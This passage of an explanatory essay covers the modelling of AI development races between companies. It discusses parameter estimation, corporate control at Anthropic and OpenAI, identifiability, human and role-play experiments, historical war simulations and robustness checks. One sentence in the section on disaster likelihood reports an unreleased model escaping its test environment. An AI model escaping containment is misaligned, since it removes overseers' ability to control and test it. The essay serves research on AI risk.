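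The same conversion makes the prize worth about $6.5 trillion, or $28 trillion if a round lasts a month. Share prices offer a rough check. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so at the share price of $98.85 that Parekh quotes, all of Anthropic is worth roughly $1.7 trillion. Investors who gave it a one-in-five chance of winning could value the prize at no more than about $8.4 trillion, even if they thought the rest of the business was worth nothing. This rules out the $28 trillion figure for those investors, but a founder or a government might also value winning for reasons that bring shareholders no money.

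The filing for Anthropic's share sale suggests a large prize. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay, which included the six-week delay. If investors had believed that a few weeks could decide a winner-takes-all race, the delay alone should have lowered the price. The rise is only weak evidence against such a race, because it covers one morning and investors may have expected rivals to slow down too, since the essay also proposed limits for the whole industry.

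### How likely a disaster is

The private risk affects the results most and has the least evidence behind it. The best-known figures come from surveys. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. The spread among respondents can help a modeller decide how far apart to set two factions' estimates.

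But these are not estimates of p_r, which concerns only one developer's own losses. The survey question covered harm to everyone from everyone's AI. A person could give a 5% chance of extinction because they expect companies to be careful, and still think that a careless company would almost certainly fail.

Experts also disagree about what precautions achieve. Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown. The game makes the optimistic assumption that a developer that always plays Safe faces no risk. If careful developers still had a 30% chance of a setback, the risk above which Safe behaviour spreads would rise from 0.78 to 0.84 at s = 1.5, and the modeller would have to estimate that chance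 too.

Incidents are a more direct source. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. That failure delayed training but was far milder than a setback in the game. The absence of worse events proves little, because even ten rushed releases without a ruinous setback would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 26% per release. Later models may also be more dangerous than earlier ones.

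### How often people leave

Turnover should be easier to measure because people's names are public, but so few companies are in the race that any estimate is imprecise. Suppose a modeller follows five companies for two years and sees one chief executive dismissed. The estimated rate is 10% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. Adding ordinary technology companies would narrow the interval, but the modeller would have to assume that their boards behave like those of AI developers.

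To set a departure rate for safety staff, a modeller needs to know how many left and how many there were to begin with. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations at OpenAI but gives neither number. Counting arrivals can overstate turnover. Two of the four sitting members of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board joined between June and October 2026, but they may have filled seats that were already empty.

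### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Documented control rights are a better starting point for the weights of a company's parts than a modeller's intuition. Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes two special shares, neither of which pays its holder anything, Lichtenberg reports:

- One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board.
- The other belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors.

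If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is split the same way as the public shareholders'. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of the for-profit company, slightly less than Microsoft, but could appoint and remove all of that company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation could also halt the release of an AI model, so a modeller could represent that committee as a faction with a veto. Anthropic's trust has no such role in individual releases, so its powers belong in the part of the simulation that determines who leads the company.

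Even exact voting shares do not translate directly into weights. Suppose Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the votes, want 12 weeks of testing and the public shareholders, with 49.9%, want none. Averaging by votes gives about six weeks, but a majority vote gives 12, so the founders have nearly all of the power with barely half of the votes. Managers normally decide testing times anyway, without a shareholder vote.

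Formal rights can also overstate what a group controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, a pseudonym, 2026) reports that before the share sale, the trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. A model based on the written majority would have given control to the trust, even though the shareholders' directors would have prevailed if they voted together. The trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it works as an AI safety body. Giving its trustees the beliefs of a safety faction would therefore be another guess.

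People without votes can matter too. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they helped bring Sam Altman back. The researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra also had influence that does not appear in any share register. Testers had also complained about the rush in 2025, and one called it "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). A weight estimated from either episode would probably predict the other poorly.

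### Two companies that make the same choices

If control rights are not enough to set the weights, a modeller may not be able to work them out from what a company does either. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, and then no amount of data on that behaviour can show which set is right. Statisticians call this problem identifiability.

Imagine two companies that average their factions' risk estimates. In both, the product team puts p_r at 0.7.

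| | Safety team's weight | Safety team's estimate | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 25% | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Company B | 50% | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Company A has a weak safety team that is very worried, and Company B has a strong one that is only slightly more worried than its colleagues. Both companies play Safe when the speed advantage is below about 1.3 and Unsafe when it is above. Watching them for longer, or against other rivals, would not distinguish them, because their choices depend only on the average level of worry in each company, weighted by each team's strength.

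Real data would be even less informative. If a company plays Safe at s = 1.2 and Unsafe at s = 1.5, an observer can infer only that its average estimate is between about 0.72 and 0.78. Even an observer who knew that the safety team's estimate was 0.9 and the product team's was 0.7 could only narrow the safety team's weight to between 11% and 39%.

This difference changes how the companies respond to interventions. Raising the safety team's weight by ten percentage points increases the average by 0.02 in Company A and 0.01 in Company B. If new evidence instead convinces both safety teams that a setback is certain, the average rises to 0.78 in Company A and 0.85 in Company B. Company A then stays careful up to a speed advantage of about 1.5, and Company B up to about 2.2. A regulator deciding whether to strengthen safety teams or give them better evidence would need to know which company it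 was dealing with.

Some events that affect only one part of a company can separate the two cases. But if both safety teams resigned and the product teams took over, both averages would fall to 0.7 and the companies would still look identical. Records of internal votes, or testimony like that from the OpenAI trial, would reveal more than another year of product releases.

### Working with unknown numbers

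The simplest response is to try a range of values. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* varies s from 1 to 5 and p_r from 0 to 1, which gives 357 combinations, while keeping b and B fixed. Trying every combination becomes impractical for divided actors, because five values for each of the seven extra numbers give 78,125 combinations for one developer and about 6.1 billion for two. A modeller can draw combinations at random instead, but the results can't be read as probabilities because they depend on the ranges chosen. At s = 1.5, Safe behaviour spreads in 22% of draws if p_r ranges from 0 to 1, and in none if it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

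Another option is to ask experts, as Bruce Bueno de Mesquita did for his bargaining model. Experts can narrow the range of plausible values, especially if the questions match the model's definitions. But outsiders rarely know who has influence inside a company, and insiders may have reasons to make its safety team sound powerful. Averaging the estimates of experts who disagree as deeply as Amodei and Lifland would produce a number that neither believes. A language model can supply starting values faster, but they are still guesses.

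The most promising approach is to look for numbers that reproduce several observed patterns at once. The length of delays is mostly evidence about the speed advantage, resignations about turnover, and leaked disputes about the factions' beliefs, so each pattern can rule out values that the others allow. But a model with this many adjustable numbers can fit a short history in several ways. OpenAI shortened its testing in 2025, then paused frontier training in August 2026 and, according to Beaumont, paused its most advanced training in September. Perhaps this was because management became more worried, the safety researchers gained influence, or rivals seemed readier to slow down. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and Siddiqui reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A modeller who uses these events to choose the numbers can't also use them as an independent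 test of the model.

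## Comparing the simulation with people and past events

For independent tests, researchers have compared simulations with paid volunteers, with teams role-playing companies and governments, and with historical conflicts.

### 338 people in the AI race game

The most direct test of the AI race game is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

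Each participant played a company in one race against one other person, under the rules that Pham and colleagues later gave to language models. The race lasted at least five rounds, and only a winner could suffer a setback. The prize of 100 was worth £2. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each player could see the other's last move, earnings, risk and progress.

Choosing Unsafe sometimes makes sense in this game, even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once and then Safe finishes half a step ahead of a player who always chooses Safe. One Unsafe round out of nine carries a 10% risk, so this player can expect to earn about 99, compared with 59 for each of two players who always choose Safe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player can earn more by losing. A player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a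 step behind and earns 16.6 with no risk, but would earn 6.8 by choosing Unsafe from the start.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful at a risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
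|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The data rule out a large difference between the two higher risk levels, but there could be a difference of about five percentage points.

The researchers added the 10% group later, because people were not behaving as the original model predicted. An updated model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and these players did choose Unsafe more often. But the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality and paired players' influence on each other.

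### What predicted a player's next move

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han used a regression to look for other patterns, estimating how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with each factor.

The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 1.9 (coefficient 0.64, p = 0.001). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. People who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. That coefficient was 0.29 in the simplest version of the analysis, but it fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant at the 5% level after adding the other factors.

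The effect of falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest version gives the following results:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of being one step further ahead on the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 7% lower |
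| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

Reasonable evidence that players who were behind were more likely to rush exists only for rounds in which both players had just played Safe. Even that result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the first move (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe, players who were ahead were more likely than those behind to do so again. As with the language models, they may have been ahead because they had rushed. Modellers should therefore be wary of programming agents to rush whenever they fall behind.

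The size of the rival's influence is also uncertain. In the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.28 (p = 0.057). An Unsafe move by the rival would then raise a 50% chance of Unsafe to only 57%. The baseline matters because some pairs may rush throughout. In such a pair, each player's move will usually match the rival's previous one, even if neither is reacting to the other.

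Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients show associations, not the causal effect of one move on the next. The results about the rival, the first move and race position also came from exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The regression leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Its best version scores 0.04 on a measure of fit for which 0.2 to 0.4 would be excellent.

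The paper recommends policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment did not test this recommendation, because every player faced one rival and the same prize. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about divided organisations, since each company was one person. A follow-up could assign each company to three people with different bonuses, have some groups decide by majority vote and give one member a veto in others, and compare the groups with people playing alone.

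### Fitting a model to the players

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. With strong selection (β = 2), its predictions are very different from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Model with β = 2 | Tossing a coin | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% Unsafe | 50% Unsafe | 64% Unsafe |
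| 60% | 98% Unsafe | 50% Unsafe | 56% Unsafe |
| 90% | 2% Unsafe | 50% Unsafe | 56% Unsafe |

The model predicts that Unsafe play collapses as the risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people's play hardly changed over that range. Its prediction for the middle group is also fragile, because the switch from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe play begins just above 60%.

The model comes closer to the human data with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 5% instead of 2%. Both changes make the simulated players less responsive to payoffs. With no selection, the four strategies would be equally common and the model would predict 50% Unsafe at every risk level, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into another of the four. The human figures were all fairly close to 50%, so adding randomness improves the fit whatever the reason for people's behaviour. The fitted model is still better than a coin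 flip in one respect, because it predicts more Unsafe play at low risk.

This is a weak test because the researchers chose the strategies and the settings after seeing the data. The model has two adjustable settings and three average levels of Unsafe play to match, so many different models could probably do about as well. For example, a group in which everyone chooses at random has the same average as a group in which half the people always play Unsafe. The order of each person's moves would distinguish the two groups.

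The fitted β also has no clear meaning in this experiment, because it describes copying. The participants played a single race and did not see how other pairs were doing, so they could not copy successful strategies. The low value of β could reflect confusion, boredom, differences between people or the small prize. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973) described the general problem in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, noting that a theory that includes random processes can forecast accurately without giving much insight into why a pattern occurs.

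Modellers of AI companies therefore shouldn't treat 0.01 as a measurement of how closely companies follow their interests. A person may give little thought to a £2 prize, while a company with billions at stake can hire people to study its options. A better test would keep the fitted settings fixed and predict behaviour in a new group, such as one with a maximum risk of 30% or a much smaller prize.

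### Human teams in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races, includes governments, negotiation and secret projects, which a two-player experiment leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes observations from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, which it can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

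Several patterns recurred:

- Companies almost always raced each other when research was public.
- Companies told governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority in their own research until the end of the game.
- American companies tended to side with their government, though they often acted behind its back. Chinese companies and the Chinese government often behaved like a single team.
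- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, somebody commonly broke it.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader.

In Intelligence Rising, the gap between what companies said and did could appear without any disagreement inside a company. The same two or three people both spoke to the governments and allocated the research, and they had an incentive to persuade others to pay for safety while they worked on capabilities. In a real company, the gap could instead come from internal division, if the staff who talk to governments sincerely want more safety work but lose the argument with the product team.

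The game does divide the American government in two limited ways. There is an election every two turns, which can replace the president, and an attempt to nationalise a company may have to pass a test that represents opposition in Congress. These rules make the game more realistic, but they also influence the results that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report:

| Pattern in the games | Rule or practice that encourages it |
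|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly | Companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments act early |
| Nationalisation is easier in China | American attempts must pass extra tests |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | The game holds an election every two turns |
| Teams break AI treaties | The facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI together | The facilitator can announce a secret breakthrough as an independent discovery |

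The designers may be right about all of these things. But if they build slow governments into the game and then see slow governments, they learn little about real ones. The patterns that no rule required are more informative. For example, the Chinese company and government teams sat together and planned jointly, even though the facilitator had presented them as separate.

The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper describes most patterns with phrases such as "in most games" instead of counts, so a modeller can't use the results to estimate how often a treaty fails or a company hides its research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their views may have biased the stories.

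The results also depend on who played. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so the finding that China usually acted more responsibly than the United States reflects how mostly Western players imagined China. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. This weakens the evidence about changes of leader, because the same person played both leaders and had to pretend to have new beliefs.

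When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator almost always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, which is more striking because many players already knew and cared about AI risk. But they were near the end of a game with defined victory conditions, and did not have to live with an accident afterwards. Some teams did pause AI development at an earlier stage, which often led to a better ending.

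### Replaying the outbreak of the First World War

A simulation of a past crisis can be compared with a known outcome, unlike a role-playing game about the future. For this reason, Hermann and Hermann (1967) tried to reproduce the events of July 1914 in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*. They used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game with human players that Stuart Bremer later automated as SIPER.

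In the summer of 1961, students at Northwestern University played the leaders of five countries in two trial runs. The researchers disguised the history and the diplomatic messages so that the players would not recognise the crisis. They based their personality sketches of the leaders on small samples of historical material. Hermann and Hermann called the sketches tentative because nobody had checked whether a second reader would identify the same traits.

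Their choice of leaders is useful to anyone modelling a divided state. One of the French roles was Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official who had no legal authority to make binding decisions. France's president and its premier, who was also foreign minister, were away in Russia, and the acting premier knew little about foreign affairs and relied on Berthelot. A model based on job titles would have left him out. But for Austria-Hungary, the researchers chose Conrad, the army's chief of staff, partly because they could find more material about him than about the other leading figures. A modeller studying an AI company could make a similar mistake by giving the most influence to the executives who speak in public.

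The disguise did not fully work. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have told several players that the situation resembled the First World War. Six of the nine messengers reported noticing a similarity. This problem is harder to avoid with language models, which *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses to simulate the world wars.

Two runs were too few to show whether the simulation was accurate. If both had ended in war, the true chance of war in the simulation could still have been as low as 16% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). A perfectly accurate simulation in which war had a 30% chance would have ended in peace both times in 49% of such pairs of runs. Hermann and Hermann hesitated to publish the project and presented it mainly as an example of how to evaluate a simulation, not as a validation of this one.

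Researchers can get more evidence from a single crisis by comparing patterns in the messages instead of the final outcome. Dina Zinnes did this in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (1966), using documents from 1914 and runs of the same simulation that were not meant to imitate that crisis. For example, she tested whether countries saw more threat from the opposing alliance than from their own.

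The results depended on how she measured hostility. When she used the original simulation study's index for the simulation, hypotheses about expressed hostility that held there almost always held in the 1914 documents too. But she lacked the data to calculate that index for 1914. When she switched to simple counts of hostile themes in the simulation, most of the support there disappeared. The psychologist Dean Pruitt also pointed out that some of her hypotheses followed from others, so confirming all of them would be less impressive than it looked.

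Zinnes added that 1914 was only one case, and perhaps an unusual one because it ended in war. A simulation whose leaders always became more hostile might match 1914 but fail on crises that ended peacefully. A simulation of the OpenAI leadership crisis has the same problem. To learn how often boards dismiss chief executives, a modeller would also need to study disputes that ended without a dismissal, which outsiders rarely hear about.

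### Changing how simulated states decide

A simulation can match history because of its rules for how states interact, even if it misrepresents how they make decisions. In *Agents in Conflict*, Masad (2016) separated the two by changing how simulated states decide while keeping the rest of the model the same. He set up each version with historical data, ran it forward and compared the results with what actually happened.

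His first model was the International Interaction Game, in which states can make demands, negotiate, give in or fight. In the original version, states choose rationally. Versions with non-rational decision-making explained the historical data about as well. They also produced satisficing, accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

This result undermines the argument that states must be rational because a model of rational states fits the data. It doesn't show that states are irrational, though, since neither kind of model did clearly better. Two models with equal scores may also be right about different disputes. If both predict 70 out of 100 disputes correctly, and each gets 20 right that the other gets wrong, a researcher can look for what those disputes have in common, such as a new leader or a divided government.

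Masad also changed Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model, the bargaining model that could represent factions inside an AI company. A version based on Thomas Schelling's theory of coercion, in which threats of future harm influence an opponent, explained the data better than the original and produced a wider range of behaviour. This is evidence for including coercion in models of conflict between states, but weaker evidence for using the same rule inside a company, where a safety team and a product team threaten each other in different ways than states do.

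The better fit also needs further checks, because a model that can behave in more ways has more chances to match the data by luck. Masad left additional statistical controls to future work. One useful check would be to choose the best version using one set of conflicts and test it on another.

Masad's method would suit a comparison between unitary and divided AI developers, because it changes only what happens inside the actor. A researcher could put both kinds of developer into the same race and compare their choices with past releases and delays. The most useful cases would be those where the two models predict different choices. One such case would arise if cutting corners became less rewarding but a product team vetoed the return to Safe. To find one in the historical record, the researcher would need to know that the incentives had changed while the company's estimate of the risk had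 not.

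## Checking whether a result comes from the design

A simulation can match what people or states did because of a detail that its designer added only to make the program run. Six checks help a modeller to find such details:

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Have someone else rebuild the model from its description | The new version gives different results |
| 2. Vary all the numbers together | The result reverses in combinations nobody had tried |
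| 3. Replace incidental assumptions | The result disappears, although the main idea is the same |
| 4. Compare the divided actor with a unitary twin that has the same average beliefs | The twin behaves the same way |
| 5. Shuffle which faction holds which power | The result appears only when one particular faction holds the power |
| 6. Choose the outcome measure before running the model | The result appears on one measure and not on others |

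### Errors and artefacts

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines the two kinds of problem these checks look for. An error is a difference between what the modeller thinks the program does and what it does. An artefact occurs when the program does what the modeller intended, but the modeller is wrong about which assumption produces the result.

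A very small error can change a race's outcome. Suppose a race is 11 steps long and an Unsafe developer moves 1.1 steps per round. The developer should finish in round ten and win alone. But computers store 1.1 only approximately, and adding it ten times in standard double-precision arithmetic gives 10.999999999999998. The Unsafe developer therefore plays an eleventh round, in which its Safe rival also finishes, and they share the prize.

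Galán and colleagues distinguish a model's core assumptions, which the modeller considers important, from its accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program needs them. An artefact is a result that depends on an accessory assumption the modeller thought made no difference. In their example, agents live on a grid of squares, and the main result disappears if the squares become hexagons. Rereading the code would not reveal this, because the code contains no mistake. Once the modeller knows that the grid matters, the finding is a result about square grids and no longer an artefact.

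### Rebuilding a famous model

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model of how groups enforce social norms. Each of 20 agents can cheat, which earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. Agents differ in boldness (how readily they cheat) and vengefulness (how often they punish). After every four rounds, the more successful agents leave more copies of their strategies, with occasional mutations.

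Punishing lowers an agent's own score, so agents that leave it to others score higher and the norm against cheating collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees cheating and ignores it. The norm held in all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times, for a million generations each time. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When hardly anyone cheats, agents are unlikely to get caught ignoring a cheat, so vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. If it is low when cheating resumes, cheats do well and the norm breaks down.

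They also changed some of the settings, one at a time:

| Change to the metanorm model | Result over 200,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Punishing non-punishers costs both sides 90% less | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from cheating raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
| Random pairs of agents compete to be copied | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |

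In the third result, a larger temptation to cheat surprisingly keeps vengefulness high. Some cheating continues, which gives agents more chances to catch those who fail to punish it.

Axelrod could not have found most of this, because computers in 1986 were too slow. But his paper also left out the rule the program needs to keep the population at exactly 20. Galan and Izquierdo had to choose their own, and they report that changing how the model handles generations in which every agent earns the same payoff can significantly affect the long-run results. Probably only someone rebuilding the model from its description would notice such a gap.

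Run length also matters in the AI race game, although there the time horizon can be too long. Suppose 100 developers all start Safe at p_r = 0.6, with β = 0.01, and one strategy review in 1,000 turns a developer Unsafe at random. Each developer that turns Unsafe this way has an 11% chance of converting everyone else, so the first to succeed appears after about 9,100 reviews on average, or 91 per developer. A simulation that stopped after ten reviews per developer would usually show a Safe population, while the standard long-run calculation gives an Unsafe one. If AI companies have time for only a few races, the short simulation is more relevant.

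The AI race game has been only partly rebuilt. *Humans Are More Diverse* reproduced the two-player game from the experiment with people and checked that its program applied the rules correctly. But Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who ran the original experiment, also worked on this paper, so they could easily have filled any gaps in the published description from memory.

### Why changing one number at a time is not enough

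Suppose a developer takes a weighted average of its two teams' estimates of the private risk, which are 0.6 for the product team and 0.9 for the safety team. The safety team's estimate initially gets 25% of the weight, and the speed advantage s is 1.5. The modeller wants to know whether giving the safety team more weight, or reducing s, would make the developer careful.

| Safety team's weight | s = 1.5 (plays Safe above 0.78) | s = 1.2 (plays Safe above 0.72) |
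|---|---|---|
| 25% (average estimate 0.675) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% (average estimate 0.75) | Unsafe | Safe |

Changing either number alone from its top-left value has no effect, but changing both alters the developer's behaviour. A modeller who tried only the two single changes would wrongly report that neither the safety team's influence nor the speed advantage matters.

Changing one number at a time tests a smaller share of the possible combinations as a model grows. Dividing a developer into three factions with changing leaders adds seven numbers. If each has a low and a high value, there are 128 combinations, and this method covers eight of them. Running all 128 is easy when the agents follow written rules, and the modeller can then report which combinations produce the result instead of giving a single answer.

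*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* makes this check only in part. For short races, it varies the speed advantage and the private risk together, with the chance of detection fixed at 50%. For very long races, it varies detection and risk together, with the speed advantage fixed at 1.5. The selection intensity β is always 1, which means developers almost always copy a higher earner, so the paper cannot show whether uneven networks would help if copying were less reliable.

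### Replacing an incidental rule

In the AI race game, a Safe developer gets no prize even if its Unsafe rival has a setback. This rule is incidental, but changing it can move the dilemma zone a long way.

Suppose instead that the whole prize goes to the surviving developer if the other has a setback, and that setbacks are independent. If the prize is large enough to ignore the round payoffs, the average payoffs in units of B/(2W) are:

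- Safe against Safe: 1
- Safe against Unsafe: 2p_r
- Unsafe against Safe: 2s(1 − p_r)
- Unsafe against Unsafe: s(1 − p_r²)

Developers as a group do better Safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r²). Safe behaviour spreads when

1 + 2p_r > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r²).

The other incidental choice is whether to score developers by earnings per round or over the whole race. With s = 1.5, the four combinations put the dilemma zone in very different places:

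| Scoring | Nobody inherits the prize | The survivor takes the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.59 |
| Earnings over the whole race | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.45 |

With the usual scoring, letting the survivor take the prize almost eliminates the dilemma. At s = 3 this rule reverses the dilemma, because Safe behaviour spreads above 0.77 but developers as a group do better by being Safe only above 0.82. Which rule is right depends on the kind of accident. A company that has to withdraw a faulty product may lose the market to a careful rival, but an accident that turns the public against AI could leave no prize for anyone.

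### Testing the division itself

To find out what dividing an actor adds, a modeller can compare it with a unitary twin, a single decision-maker whose estimate is the weighted average of the factions' estimates. Both run in the same races with the same random numbers. If the factions also decide by averaging with fixed weights, the algebra of the AI race game implies that the divided actor and its twin must make identical choices. Any difference is then an error in the program, so this comparison is an easy first test.

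Under other decision rules, the divided developer and its twin can behave differently, but the difference may have a simpler explanation than internal politics. When a randomly chosen part runs each race, the earlier developer with risk estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 plays Safe in a third of races, while its twin never does. But a single decision-maker who played Safe in a random third of races would give the same results as the divided developer. The effect may therefore come from unpredictability, which doesn't require factions, so the modeller needs to include this decision-maker as a second twin.

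Detecting small differences also requires many runs. A modeller needs about 1,560 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Unsafe races from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

Reassigning the factions' powers tests whether the result comes from the power or from the faction that holds it. Suppose the same three factions decide by majority vote, but one of them can veto Unsafe. If the safety team has the veto, the developer plays Safe. If management or the product team has it, the developer plays Unsafe, because neither wants to use the veto. A modeller who had tried only the first arrangement might conclude that vetoes make companies careful, when only a veto held by the most worried faction does. That narrower result would still help a regulator decide who should be able to stop a release.

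If language models play the factions, the modeller should also swap the teams' names and the order in which they speak. Otherwise the modeller could mistake an effect of the words "safety team" for an effect of the veto.

### Choosing the measure in advance

Two simulations can have the same amount of Unsafe play but differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose p_r = 0.6. In one simulation, both developers rush throughout half of the races and are careful throughout the rest. In the other, both rush in half of the rounds of every race.

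| Pattern | Races with at least one setback | Races in which both have a setback |
|---|---|---|
| Rush throughout half of the races | 42% | 18% |
| Rush in half of the rounds of every race | 51% | 9% |

Both patterns average 0.6 setbacks per race. A modeller who saw the results before choosing a measure could pick one that made either pattern look safer. With ten independent measures, each tested at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows an effect when none exists.

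*Humans Are More Diverse* counts a result as confirmatory only if the researchers fixed and recorded the procedure, language model, prompts, number of races and reasons for excluding data before looking at the data. If the program cannot read an agent's answer, it substitutes a move, and the whole race counts as contaminated because that move affects every later round. The paper describes its own findings as exploratory.

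### What agreement between models proves

Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether passing all these checks makes a result more likely to be true.

The biologist Richard Levins started the argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime to make, so usable models contain false simplifications, and a result might depend on them. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result that the models share a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

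He also gave an example that fails this test. In some simple models, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. Adding predators from outside to the simplest of these models can reverse the result. Suppose an area can support 100 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.5. The population then settles at 100 × (1 − 0.5/r), where r is the growth rate, which gives 50 animals when r is 1 and 75 when r is 2.

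Orzack and Sober (1993) questioned Levins's method in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, their main objection was that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true. Levins wanted the method for cases in which every model is false, and models that share a false assumption can agree on a false result.

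All four versions of the AI race game in the previous table contain a dilemma zone at s = 1.5, although one zone is tiny. But all four also assume that one prize matters more than everything else and that a large population of developers copies whoever earns more. If either assumption is false for real AI companies, the agreement among the versions does not protect against that error.

Levins replied that his method does not replace observation. Scientists use evidence to choose the assumptions that the models share and to test the predictions.

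Weisberg's answer is that robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim, and that other evidence has to show whether its condition holds. His example is a set of models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators per prey animal is

rb/m,

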